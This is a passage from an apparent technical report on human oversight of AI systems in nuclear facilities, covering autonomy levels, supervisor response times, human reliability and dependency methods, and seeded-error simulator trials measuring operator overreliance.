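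The US Department of Energy (DOE) is far more optimistic. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes how a DOE team used AI to convert a safety analysis document into a 208-page licence application. The department says this took one day, whereas a team of people typically needs four to six weeks. It worked on the demonstration with two national laboratories, Microsoft, the AI company Everstar and the NRC. Rian Bahran, a senior DOE official, said AI could transform how companies prepare submissions while they uphold the highest safety standards.

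The NRC relies on experts to check AI outputs. Nicholas Buggs, its chief enterprise architect, told a symposium that subject experts are present throughout and that "we're always validating, always looking at the outputs". His statement does not show how well they do this. FedScoop does not report how many errors the 208-page draft contained, how many the reviewers caught, or how long they spent looking. It is also unclear whether the single day included their review.

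The NRC's review of a real application would add another check, but its independence would depend on how staff carried it out. If they used a language model similar to the applicant's to look for gaps, both models might fail to notice that the condition about the valves was missing. Stein points out that existing NRC guidance on human factors covers applicants' and licensees' systems, but not how the NRC conducts its own reviews.

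Careful review need not cancel the time saved. At ten minutes a page, one expert could read the 208 pages in about 35 hours, roughly a working week, and the whole process would still take far less than a month. An expert given one eight-hour day would have just over two minutes a page to read the text, open each source and look for what the draft left out.

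## Analysing human supervision of AI with limited control

An engineer reviewing a licence application can pause to check the draft against its sources. Someone supervising an AI system that moves a valve or a robot arm may not be able to pause, because the system keeps acting unless somebody stops it. A licensee that relies on this supervisor for safety must show that the supervisor could notice a wrong action and stop it in time. Safety engineers have methods for analysing such tasks, but each needs information that an AI developer may be unable to supply.

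### What limited control means

Adelard's report for ONR sorts AI systems into four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information or insight | Interprets it and decides |
| Advice | Suggests actions | Reviews each suggestion and must actively accept it |
| Limited control | Makes simple decisions and takes actions of limited scope without authorisation, such as moving one actuator or changing a setting up to a fixed limit | Provides some oversight, and can intervene or veto |
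| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions that affect several interdependent systems | Probably has limited oversight |

Suppose an AI system regulates the cooling water to a heat exchanger and may set the valve anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent open. If a setting is wrong and the operator is too distracted to intervene, the valve moves anyway. If the system could only advise, the same inattention would leave the valve where it was.

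The fixed limit restricts how far the valve can move, but a move within the limit can still be wrong. If engineers can show that every position between 40 and 60 per cent is safe in all plant conditions, the plant can tolerate a wrong output and doesn't need the supervisor for safety. Adelard points out that a random number generator would pass this test too, so the licensee must also show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller. If some positions are sometimes unsafe, other equipment or a person must keep the valve out of them at those times.

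Adelard also warns that these models can react erratically to small changes in their inputs. Noise from a temperature sensor could make the valve swing back and forth within its limits. Adelard advises ONR that developers of assurance methods should try them on systems with up to limited control before fully autonomous ones.

### In command, in the loop and on the loop

The same report describes three forms of human oversight. With a human in command, the AI acts only on request and performs only specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person mediates all decisions or only the key ones. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and intervenes when necessary. For the cooling valve, the operator would request each adjustment in the first case, approve each one in the second, and monitor them in the third, stepping in if needed.

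Adelard considers in-the-loop oversight the most realistic for nuclear uses, with in-command oversight for more critical uses or for introducing a new system. But under its definition of limited control, the AI acts without authorisation and the operator can only veto or intervene, which is on-the-loop oversight. A licensee might therefore write "human in the loop" in a safety case even though nobody approves individual actions. The safety case would be clearer if it stated what the system does when the operator does nothing.

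The report credits the three forms to an "EU AI Safety Act", which appears to be a mistake, since the EU's law is the Artificial Intelligence Act. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) summarises the Act's oversight requirement as designing high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene. The Act's article on oversight does not use the three labels. They come from non-binding ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up. The guidelines also define "human in command" more broadly, as the power to decide whether and when to use a system. Choosing one of the labels would therefore not show that a licensee complies with EU law.

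### The supervisor's task

In their 2023 sandbox, ONR and the Environment Agency considered AI for a robot in a glovebox, a sealed box in which technicians handle radioactive material through gloves fixed to its wall. Technicians now do this work by hand, which takes a lot of labour and exposes them to radiation. The main hazards are a leak, which could create large amounts of radioactive waste, and harm to the operator.

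The sandbox covered two ways of using the AI. In the autonomous mode, the AI moves the arms while a person supervises from elsewhere. The AI may plan a whole task, which goes beyond limited control, but the box confines what the arms can reach. In the mode the sandbox report calls supervisory, a person moves the arms by remote control while the AI supervises and pushes back through the controls to prevent a collision. Overreliance is possible in both modes. In the supervisory mode, for example, a technician who has learned to expect resistance before a collision may take a lack of resistance as proof that the path is clear.

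In the autonomous mode, the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, recognise the error, decide what to do, take over and bring the robot to a safe state. Adelard gives ONR a more detailed list of error-handling steps, which the table applies to a hypothetical fault.

| Step | Example in the glovebox |
|---|---|
| Problem detection: a concern that something may be wrong | The supervisor thinks the arm is moving lower than usual |
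| Problem indication: telling someone who can investigate | The supervisor calls the robot engineer |
| Error detection: realising that there is an error | They see that the arm is reaching for the wrong container |
| Error indication: reporting it to someone who can act, if the finder cannot | The engineer tells the shift manager |
| Error investigation: observing the system, examining it or asking colleagues | The engineer compares the video with the robot's log |
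| Error explanation: locating the error and its causes | A lamp has failed, and the model has mistaken a shadow for the edge of a container |
| Error control: preventing further harm | The supervisor stops the arm |
| Error correction: making sure the same error does not happen again | Engineers replace the lamp, add a check on the lighting and retest the system |

The supervisor should usually stop the arm first, before anyone knows about the lamp, even though the table lists that step near the end. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they feel it necessary, even if the investigation then finds nothing wrong. If a licensee criticises people for needless stops, they will probably make fewer of them, but may also be slower to stop the arm when the danger is real.

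The supervisor also needs a visible sign that the AI is going wrong. Adelard calls unwanted AI behaviours, such as hallucination or data drift, "pathologies". Each is caused by flaws in the data, algorithm or software, and may have symptoms that people can observe. In the lamp example, the cause is training images taken only in good light, and a hesitating arm would be a symptom. But if the arm moves smoothly to the wrong container, there is no obvious symptom, and the supervisor could discover the error only from other evidence, such as the container's label or weight.

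### Ten seconds or ten minutes

Even an obvious symptom of an error may appear too late for the supervisor to prevent harm. Suppose a robotic arm is 50 centimetres from the glovebox wall and moving towards it at 5 centimetres a second, so it will hit the wall in 10 seconds. If the supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice, 3 to recognise the error, 3 to decide and 1 to press the stop button, and the arm takes another half-second to stop, the total is 11.5 seconds, so even a competent and attentive supervisor would fail to prevent the collision.

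A more complicated fault takes far longer to understand. Johnsen and Park, who study control in industries such as oil and gas and transport, note that people can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. The time varies by task, and a nuclear crew may be faster with a familiar fault. Even so, a supervisor's ability to press a button in one second is poor evidence that the supervision will work.

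Participants in the sandbox proposed that, if the AI failed, the system would automatically enter a safe state and clearly indicate the fault. The operator would then have enough time to decide whether the robot needed reassessment, recovery or maintenance, which is better than relying on the operator to stop the arm in time.

An automatic stop works only if the equipment can detect the failure. A force limit can stop an arm that presses on the wall, but not one that gently picks up the wrong container. The participants also asked whether a safe state exists. A stopped arm might be holding an open container, and somebody would still have to close it.

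### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator becomes a monitor, and people are poor at monitoring for rare events. When the operator does have to intervene, the situation is typically unusual and the operator is out of practice. More automation can therefore require more operator training.

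Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the heat exchanger slowly becomes blocked, and the AI keeps the temperature steady by opening the cooling valve one percentage point a day, starting from 50 per cent. The temperature looks normal for ten days. On the eleventh, the valve is at its 60 per cent limit and the temperature begins to rise. The operator then takes over a blocked exchanger with less spare cooling than on the first day. An operator who had watched the valve position as well as the temperature could have caught the fault a week earlier.

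*AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article by the human factors consultancy Human Reliability, calls the return of control to a person the "handback problem". The person must work out what has happened and what the AI has already done, then act with skills that may have faded. The cooling valve gives a clear trigger for the handover when it reaches a known limit, but a model may give no signal when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

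### Deciding who does what

The analysis starts with allocation of functions, which means deciding which tasks to assign to people and which to the machine. The analyst needs a list of the tasks and a realistic idea of how well people and the machine perform each one. Engineers have long used general comparisons, such as a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts, in which machines are better at speed and consistency and people are better at judgement and improvisation.

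An analyst might give the robot the ordinary containers and the technician the unusual ones. This is sensible if someone can sort the containers beforehand by size or label. But the technician needs to get the containers that are unusual to the model, and the developer may not know which those are. If a container looks normal to a person but has a reflection on its lid that the model has never encountered, the rule would assign it to the robot.

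Adelard tells ONR that oversight should depend on how critical the function is, how much autonomy the AI has and what the interface lets people do. If people cannot adequately control the system, the licensee may have to reduce its autonomy. For the glovebox, sandbox participants suggested phases in which the AI learns from the operator, then works under supervision, then autonomously. This would provide evidence about the AI before its autonomy is increased. Evidence about how well the supervisor performs is less durable, because someone who handled containers by hand last month is likely to spot more errors than the same person after two years of watching.

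### Task analysis

Task analysis breaks a job into steps and records what a person needs to know, decide and do at each one. The analyst gets this information from procedures, interviews and observation, and can add timings to see whether the steps fit into the time available.

Human Reliability describes how AI can turn a three-step task into seven steps. In the conventional task, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, the software monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and confirms or overrides it. The AI then makes the adjustment, the operator monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the AI's log before approving. The operator no longer adjusts the valve but must judge the AI's recommendation, a step that a plan to "automate valve adjustment" could easily leave out.

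The written procedure may also differ from what people do. Dominic Furniss, who wrote the article, found in an earlier project that experienced intensive-care nurses sometimes gave urgent, low-risk medicines without a prescription because no doctor was available, although hospital rules forbade it. An automated system that followed the rules exactly could have delayed treatment or led the nurses to invent a workaround. In a glovebox, a technician might routinely feel through the glove whether a lid has seated properly. If the procedure doesn't mention this check, the robot's designers may leave it out.

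The hardest information for a supervisor to obtain is when to act. An ordinary instruction might be "if pressure exceeds 10 bar, open the relief valve". The equivalent for an AI system, "if the AI makes a wrong move, stop it", does not define a wrong move. Analysts can write substitutes, such as "stop the arm if it leaves a marked area", but these cover only foreseen errors. To catch other errors, the supervisor needs to know how to do the job, so Adelard expects operators to be able, in a sense, to perform the AI's task themselves or with conventional tools.

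### Finding the possible errors

Once the steps are clear, an analyst can ask how each could go wrong. A common method is SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), which David Embrey presented at a conference on human factors in nuclear power in 1986. The analyst classifies each step as an action, a check, a search for information, a communication or a choice. The analyst then uses a standard list to identify credible errors for that type of step, such as doing an action too late or omitting a check, and records the consequence of each error, any chance to recover and a possible remedy. Part of such an analysis for the glovebox might look like this.

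| Step | Possible error | Consequence | Chance to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI selects a container | It selects the wrong one | Incompatible materials could be mixed | The supervisor compares the label with the work order |
| The supervisor checks the selection | They omit the check because the AI is usually right | The wrong container moves on | A later weight measurement |
| The supervisor stops the arm | They stop it too late | The arm strikes the wall | An automatic force limit |
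| The supervisor takes manual control | They misjudge the arm's position | The arm tips a container | A display of the arm's actual position |

The rows about the supervisor are based on long experience of how people fail. The row about the AI is much less complete because nobody can list every wrong output. The consultancy Human Reliability proposes adding AI failures, such as hallucination and misidentification, and interaction failures, such as not understanding what the AI is currently doing. These are useful prompts, but they come from a blog post that was drafted with an AI assistant and reports no test of whether they help analysts find more errors.

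Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a more systematic way to question the AI's output. They draw the person and the AI as two linked cycles of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. At each point where information passes between them, the analyst considers six properties:

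- **Accuracy:** how often the output is acceptable.
- **Bias:** whether the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern.
- **Variability:** whether the same input always gives the same output.
- **Stability:** how much a small change in the input alters the output.
- **Uncertainty:** how the system handles doubtful inputs and reports its own confidence.
- **Robustness:** whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the system's intended range.

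Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system that recommends a landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If a recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller might ignore it or accept it without understanding it. They then trace this delay to possible causes, such as data at the edge of the system's range or a landing order that keeps changing after small changes in the input.

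An analyst can ask all six questions about the cooling valve without knowing how the model works inside. Answering them still requires tests, and the tests may miss the situation that matters. Similarly, Adelard's proposal to ONR would have analysts examine the whole system from several viewpoints, using prompts drawn from known AI pathologies. The proposal also recommends research to build a list of these pathologies, so analysts do not yet have a complete one.

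### Estimating the chance of failure

Human reliability analysis estimates the probabilities of selected human errors. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes one current NRC method. An analyst defines a failure, such as "the supervisor does not stop the arm before it reaches the wall", and identifies the critical tasks. The analyst then considers how people could fail at each stage, from detecting the problem to carrying out the response, or in coordinating with others. Conditions such as stress or poor displays raise the probability of failure, as does too little time.

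An event tree starts with an event, branches each time a safeguard succeeds or fails, and combines the probabilities along each path. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the AI produces a wrong output with probability 0.02, the supervisor accepts a wrong output with probability 0.4, and a second checker fails to catch the error with probability 0.3.

| Path through the event tree | Calculation | Probability per use |
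|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | 1 − 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The output is wrong, and the supervisor rejects it | 0.02 × 0.6 | 0.012 |
| The supervisor accepts it, and the checker recovers the error | 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.0056 |
| The supervisor accepts it, and the checker does not recover the error | 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.0024 |

The last path leads to an unrecovered error 2.4 times in 1,000 uses. If the second checker has seen the same AI output before checking, and fails with probability 0.8, the rate rises to 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0064, or 6.4 times in 1,000 uses. With no second checker, it would be 8 times in 1,000. The independent checker catches 70 per cent of the errors that the supervisor accepts, compared with 20 per cent for a checker who has seen the AI output.

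This comparison suggests prioritising the checker's independence over the AI's accuracy. Halving the AI's error rate to 0.01, with the influenced checker still in place, would reduce the result from 6.4 to 3.2 per 1,000. Restoring the checker's independence would reduce it to 2.4 without improving the AI. Halving the error rate may also help less than calculated, because people tend to check a more accurate system less.

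The figure of 0.02 is the hardest to justify. Participants in the ONR and Environment Agency sandbox, like the three regulators in 2024, saw no way to quantify an AI component's reliability. They also feared that such figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. Even an error rate measured in a trial may not hold after a lamp fails or a motor ages.

The meaning of "per use" is equally uncertain for a system that acts continuously. A diagnostic assistant answers separate questions, whereas the cooling valve may move 1,000 times a day. At 0.0024 per movement, an unrecovered error would occur more than twice a day, but nobody reviews each movement. The analyst would have to define a larger unit, such as one disturbance in the cooling system. "Accepting" the output would then mean failing to intervene before the disturbance causes harm.

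The tree also assumes that nothing goes wrong after a correct output. If the supervisor needlessly takes over in 2 per cent of those cases and makes a harmful error in 10 per cent of the takeovers, the probability of harm from needless takeovers is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.002 per use, almost as large as the 0.0024 from wrong outputs. An operator who rarely practises manual control could therefore undo much of the benefit of supervision by intervening when the AI is right.

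### How current methods treat dependency

Analysts use the term "dependency" for the effect of one failure on the probability of the next. In the older American method THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependency, from zero to complete, and a formula raises the probability of the second failure accordingly. At high dependency, for example, the formula averages the original probability with 1, so 0.3 becomes 0.65.

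| Dependency between supervisor and checker | Probability that the checker fails | Unrecovered errors in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| Low | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| High | 0.65 | 5.2 |
| The illustrative 0.8 used above | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 8.0 |

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's newer method, which does not use these levels, as NRC slides confirm. The analyst instead looks for specific ways the first failure makes the second more likely. The first failure may leave people with a shared wrong understanding, change the conditions for the later task, or use up staff or equipment it needs. A worksheet prompts the analyst to check for these effects when two tasks involve the same function or system, happen close together, or share personnel,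 a location or a procedure.

In the quick version of the method, the analyst gives each effect a probability and combines it with the checker's original one:

new probability = 1 − (1 − original) × (1 − effect 1) × (1 − effect 2) …

If the checker's original probability is 0.3 and two effects have illustrative values of 0.1 and 0.2, the new probability is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.50. A single effect would need a value of about 0.71 to raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.8. This method improves on THERP by stating a reason for each effect, so a licensee can see what to change.

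The five relationships do not include two people seeing the same AI output. An analyst would probably still notice the connection between a supervisor and a checker who work on the same robot, because they share a system. But if the checker works alone, a day later and with a different procedure, most of the worksheet would suggest that the two are independent. The closest match is the rule for a faulty shared procedure. If that fault is likely to cause the first failure and nobody can recover from it before the second task, Kichline and colleagues treat the second failure as certain. An analyst could argue that a wrong AI output shown to both people should be treated similarly.

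Two other rules fit AI poorly. In IDHEAS-DEP, a relevant success between two failures breaks the dependency, since it may correct a mistaken understanding. But if the success comes from following a correct AI output, it could strengthen the supervisor's trust in the next output, which is wrong. The guidance also treats the effect of closeness in time as negligible if people have at least four times as long as they need. Extra time helps a hurried supervisor only if they see a reason to check the AI's output.

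The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published the final version of a different method in 2025. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) explains that older approaches can require analysts to consider thousands of combinations of human failures. With EPRI's method, analysts start from a credible cause that could make several actions fail and briefly describe how it would do so. A natural description would be "The supervisor and the checker both believed the AI's identification of the container."

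For a group of similar failures, analysts can use the lowest individual probability of misjudgement as the chance that the shared cause causes them all. In the illustrative event tree, this would be 0.3, the lower of 0.4 and 0.3. The path would then have a probability of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, before adding the chance that the two people fail for unrelated reasons. This is close to the 0.0064 in the example, but the agreement is a coincidence of the chosen numbers and does not validate either figure.

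EPRI also provides values for crews who misjudge the situation and pursue the wrong goal, which a misleading AI diagnosis could cause. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend 5 in 10,000 if there is less than an hour to recover, and 5 in 100,000 if there is more, because extra staff can then help. These values reflect plants whose design and operating experience have made such misjudgements unlikely. It would be unsafe to assume that they still hold when software has given the whole crew, and possibly the extra staff, the same wrong diagnosis.

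Both methods are still under discussion. The NRC (2025) invited public comments on IDHEAS-DEP until January 2026. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw in EPRI's method but wanted more documentation of its technical basis. A literature search found no human reliability method whose error probabilities were measured in people receiving AI advice, though unpublished data may exist. Analysts must therefore adapt figures from other tasks or rely on expert judgement, at least until simulator trials provide better figures.

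They can still find out whether the missing figure matters. Kichline and colleagues allow an analyst to skip the dependency analysis if setting the second probability to 1 does not affect the final risk result. In the event tree, this means asking whether 8 unrecovered errors in 1,000 uses would be acceptable. For the glovebox, sandbox participants thought the key engineering change for autonomous operation was a containment strong enough to withstand any force from a faulty arm. The wall would then not leak even if a supervisor stopped the arm too late. The containment would not stop the robot from opening the wrong container, so the licensee would still need evidence of how often supervisors notice that error.

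## Testing operators with deliberately wrong outputs

A licensee can measure how often people notice an AI system's mistakes by inserting seeded errors (deliberate mistakes) into its outputs, usually in a simulator, and recording what people do. The closest established procedure in the United States is integrated system validation, which tests whether crews, displays and procedures together perform safely in realistic simulated events.

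### How integrated system validation works

The criteria are in the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), which NRC staff use to review designs for new plants and changes to existing ones. The document is not legally binding. Revision 3 (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, November 2012) is still current. It mentioned plans for a fourth revision, but NRC guidance published in January 2026 still refers to the third. O'Hara (2021) described research into problems with these validations and possible new guidance.

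The people in the test should resemble those who will use the equipment. The NRC wants licensed operators of varied ages and experience instead of instructors or engineers, and it wants tests with the minimum, normal and maximum number of people on shift. It excludes anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation, and crews picked because they perform well. Participants train until their performance is stable but do not practise the test scenarios.

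The scenarios should cover normal operation, equipment failures, accidents and conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as a sudden rise in workload. The NRC warns against choosing too many textbook accidents, or events that the applicant expects to go well. One of its examples of a difficult event is a steam generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes, so the crew needs to reason from its knowledge of the plant.

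Crews work through the scenarios on a simulator that matches the real control room in layout, data, response times and noise. People with no responsibility for the design run the test. Beforehand, the applicant chooses the measures, sets a criterion for each, and states which measures decide whether the design passes. A criterion can come from expert judgement, the performance of existing systems, or an engineering requirement, such as isolating a leak within ten minutes.

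A result that misses its criterion becomes a "human engineering discrepancy". The applicant works out how it affects people's tasks and the plant's systems, whether several small discrepancies add up to a serious one, and whether a wider problem caused it. If the design fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant should fix the cause before the design is accepted and then normally repeat the type of test that exposed it.

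### What to add when the system can be plausibly wrong

The NRC's validation criteria cover failed sensors, lost displays and faulty automation, but do not mention software that keeps working normally while giving a believable wrong answer. The NRC does ask for situations designed to create human errors, to see whether people recover from them, and a deliberately wrong AI output would fit well.

An AI adviser might never be validated. The NRC accepts that a change may not need validation if it has little effect on people's tasks, workload and likelihood of error. A licensee could say this of an advisory panel because it doesn't move valves. But if crews use the panel to choose procedures, it changes one of their most important tasks.

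The test also needs criteria for how people use the AI's outputs, because the condition of the plant may not reveal a problem. In the earlier letdown-line example, a crew that followed a wrong diagnosis lost 915 litres of coolant, while a crew with no AI lost 870. A test that measured only lost coolant would probably pass both crews, even though one used the wrong procedure and made the leak worse.

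If a crew accepts a seeded error, a better fix would help people notice wrong outputs in general. Retraining the model to avoid that one error does little good, because the testers chose it as one example of many that the model might make. To test the better fix, the licensee needs new errors and preferably new crews, and a plant with only five or six crews will soon run out of people who have not already taken part.

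The NRC expects the applicant to confirm that the installed design matches the one that passed validation. For an AI system, this should include the version of the model, its instructions and any documents it searches, since a change to any of them can change its answers. Overreliance is expensive to fix if it is first discovered during validation at the end of a project. Idaho National Laboratory recommends applying these methods throughout design. Testing a few crews on a prototype with some seeded errors could reveal the worst problems early.

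### A trial with seeded errors

Suppose a licensee wants to test an AI assistant that diagnoses faults. The testers choose several plant events and prepare four versions of each. For the letdown leak, the versions might be as follows.

| Version | What the crew sees | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | "Letdown line leaking" | How much good advice helps |
| Wrong output | "Letdown filter blocked" | How often crews make errors of commission |
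| Missing output | No message, although the assistant normally reports leaks | How often crews make errors of omission |
| No AI | Only the plant's own instruments and alarms | How hard the event is without help |

No crew should see the same event twice, so different crews get different versions of it. The crews without AI should be a separate group, because people who have just spent weeks with the assistant may have changed their habits.

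If 8 of 20 crews misdiagnose the leak after a wrong output, and 7 of 20 crews with no AI also misdiagnose it, most of the difficulty comes from the leak itself. Without the crews with no AI for comparison, the 8 misdiagnoses could easily be misread as evidence that the assistant is dangerous.

The licensee can also use the comparison to weigh benefit against harm without knowing exactly how often the AI is wrong. Suppose crews misdiagnose 10 per cent of events with no AI, 5 per cent with a correct output and 40 per cent with a wrong one. If a share *x* of the outputs is wrong, crews with AI misdiagnose 5 + 35*x* per cent of events, so the AI reduces misdiagnoses as long as fewer than one output in seven is wrong. This assumes that missing outputs are rare. It also treats all misdiagnoses as equally serious, so the licensee should repeat the calculation for the most dangerous events alone.

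The deliberate errors should vary in difficulty. An easy error contradicts a reading on the same screen, a harder one contradicts a reading on another panel, and the hardest contradicts only a measurement that a colleague would have to go and take. Before the trial, the testers can tell some experienced operators that an output is wrong and ask them to find out why. If these operators can't find the reason in the time available, a crew that misses the error in the trial is not necessarily relying too much on the AI, and the plant needs another protection against that kind of error.

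Testers can write the assistant's answers in advance, so that every crew gets the same errors. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes an online experiment that used this method. Members of the public decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer" that gave fixed responses. Its landing advice was always correct for 90 participants and correct 60 per cent of the time for another 90. It failed under a particular condition that the second group did not know about.

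Participants in that experiment made their own decision, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. This order lets researchers count how many people abandon a correct decision for a wrong one. But deciding first may protect people from wrong advice, so a nuclear trial should use this order only if crews will also decide first at the plant.

Most people would soon become wary of advice that is wrong four times in ten. The trial therefore needs a long run of correct outputs before the first error, so that crews have time to form the habit of not checking. Testers could choose the length of that run by adapting the NRC's rule that participants should reach stable performance before a validation. They could count how often crews open the evidence behind an output, wait until the count stops falling, and only then insert an error.

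If a crew can deal with ten events a day, showing it 100 correct outputs before the first wrong one takes ten days of simulator time. The licensee could instead let crews use the assistant in their ordinary training for several months before the trial, or give different crews their first wrong output after 10, 30 or 100 correct ones. If acceptance of wrong outputs is still rising between 30 and 100, it would probably be higher still after a year at work.

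Each crew provides only one clean measurement, because a crew that notices the first error will probably check more carefully afterwards. Later errors are still useful for measuring how long this caution lasts.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct outputs | The share of correct outputs that the crew acts on | Simulator records and video |
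| Acceptance of wrong outputs | The share of wrong outputs that the crew acts on | Simulator records and video |
| Time to detection | The time from when contrary evidence is available until someone questions the output | Simulator records and video |
| Situation awareness | How closely the crew's understanding of the plant matches its actual condition | Pause the simulator, hide the displays and ask whether the tank level is rising or falling |
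| Workload | The mental and physical demands of the tasks | Ratings by the crew |
| Trust | How far people say they are willing to depend on the AI | Questionnaires before and after |

Testers must decide in advance what counts as acting on an output. For a diagnosis, opening the matching procedure could count, but remarking that the diagnosis looks plausible would not. Written advice is harder to score because people can accept part of it. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people often added the AI's text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. In a maintenance instruction, this could leave two different torque values for the same bolt.

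Leaving out crews that never notice an error can make detection look faster than it was. Suppose seven of ten crews detect an error after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 minutes, and three never do. The average for the seven is 4.4 minutes, but this excludes the crews of most concern. The median for all ten is 5.5 minutes. The licensee should report this median together with the fact that 30 per cent of crews never detected the error, and should compare the detection times with the time available at the plant.

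Questions about situation awareness can change the awareness they are meant to measure. If testers pause the simulator and ask about the tank level, the crew will probably check the tank when the simulator restarts. The NRC prefers measures that interfere as little as possible, so testers could ask about several unrelated readings, or wait to ask until the crew has acted.

Operators' trust ratings should never replace the record of what they did. A crew might rate its trust at 5 out of 10 and still act on every wrong output. The NRC asks applicants to explain any disagreement between measures of the same thing, and a gap between how much a crew says it trusts the assistant and how often it accepts the outputs needs an explanation too. For example, the crew may doubt the assistant but have no time to check it.

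Testers should also record whether anyone looked at the contrary evidence before the crew acted. One crew may open the wrong procedure because nobody looked at the tank level, and another because someone saw it falling but decided the gauge was faulty. The first crew might need a more prominent display, while the second needs a better way to settle disagreements between the AI and an instrument.

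### A worked example of signal detection

People can accept a wrong output because they cannot tell it from a correct one, or because they have become ready to accept almost anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that users form an impression of how sound each output is and accept the output if that impression is above some threshold. Correct outputs seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones also seem sound enough to be accepted.

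The theory provides two measures. The first, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions made by correct and wrong outputs. It is zero if the user accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones. The second, *c*, is the position of the threshold. A negative value means the user leans towards accepting outputs.

*d′* = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

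*c* = −½ × [z(share of correct outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The table uses invented figures to compare a group of users in their first month of using an assistant with the same group after a year.

| | First month | After a year |
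|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 64% |
| z for correct outputs | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| z for wrong outputs | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| *d′* | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| *c* | −0.70 | −1.34 |

These users now accept outputs much more readily but are hardly any better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. A manager who saw only the first row would think they had learned to use the assistant well, because they now reject one correct output in 100 instead of one in 20.

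Whether the new threshold is sensible depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. Under the theory's assumptions, a user's threshold minimises total harm if:

harm from accepting a wrong output ÷ harm from rejecting a correct one = e^(*c* × *d′*) × (share of outputs that are correct ÷ share that are wrong)

If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, users in the first month behave as if accepting a wrong output were about 5 times as harmful as a needless rejection. After a year, they behave as if it were only 1.4 times as harmful. This might be right for minor defect reports, but it is far too low for instructions about a cooling pump.

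If the 40 per cent comes from 8 acceptances of 20 wrong outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent, so a trial of this size might not distinguish the first month from the later one. If users accept every correct output, z for that rate is infinite, and analysts have to adjust the counts slightly. Testers should also calculate *d′* separately for easy and hard errors, because otherwise a later test with harder errors could make the users seem to have got worse.

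### How little a small trial can rule out

If 20 independent crews each receive one seeded error and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, or one crew in seven, at 95 per cent confidence. If each crew has probability *p* of missing the error, the chance that all 20 catch it is (1 − *p*)^20, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 14 per cent.

| Independent crews, with no failures | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
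|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 20 crews misses the error, the limit rises to about 22 per cent. A licensee cannot enlarge the sample by giving five crews four errors each, because a crew with poor checking habits may miss all four, and a crew that catches the first will be more alert for the rest.

Few plants could assemble 59 crews, but plants that share a control room design could pool their results. Recruiting many participants is easier for trials of document review, because each engineer can work alone and without a simulator. Results from these trials would show how engineers treat a draft, but would not transfer directly to a crew facing an alarm.

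Small trials are much better at exposing a serious problem than at proving that crews rarely miss errors. If crews missed 40 per cent of errors, the chance that all 20 crews in a trial, given one error each, would catch theirs is about 1 in 27,000. A licensee that needs to show a failure rate below 1 per cent should therefore look for engineered protection instead of running a larger trial.

According to the NRC research behind integrated system validation, a valid test must represent the system well, represent performance well, be well designed, and support sound statistical conclusions. The NRC also tells applicants to allow a margin of error, because performance may vary more at work than in the test.

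### When participants expect errors

Operators in a simulator know that they are being watched and that something will probably go wrong. According to the NRC, this can affect the results because participants may want to excel, may want a particular outcome, or may try to work out what the testers expect and behave accordingly. A crew that suspects the trial is about AI errors will probably check outputs more often than it would on a quiet night shift.

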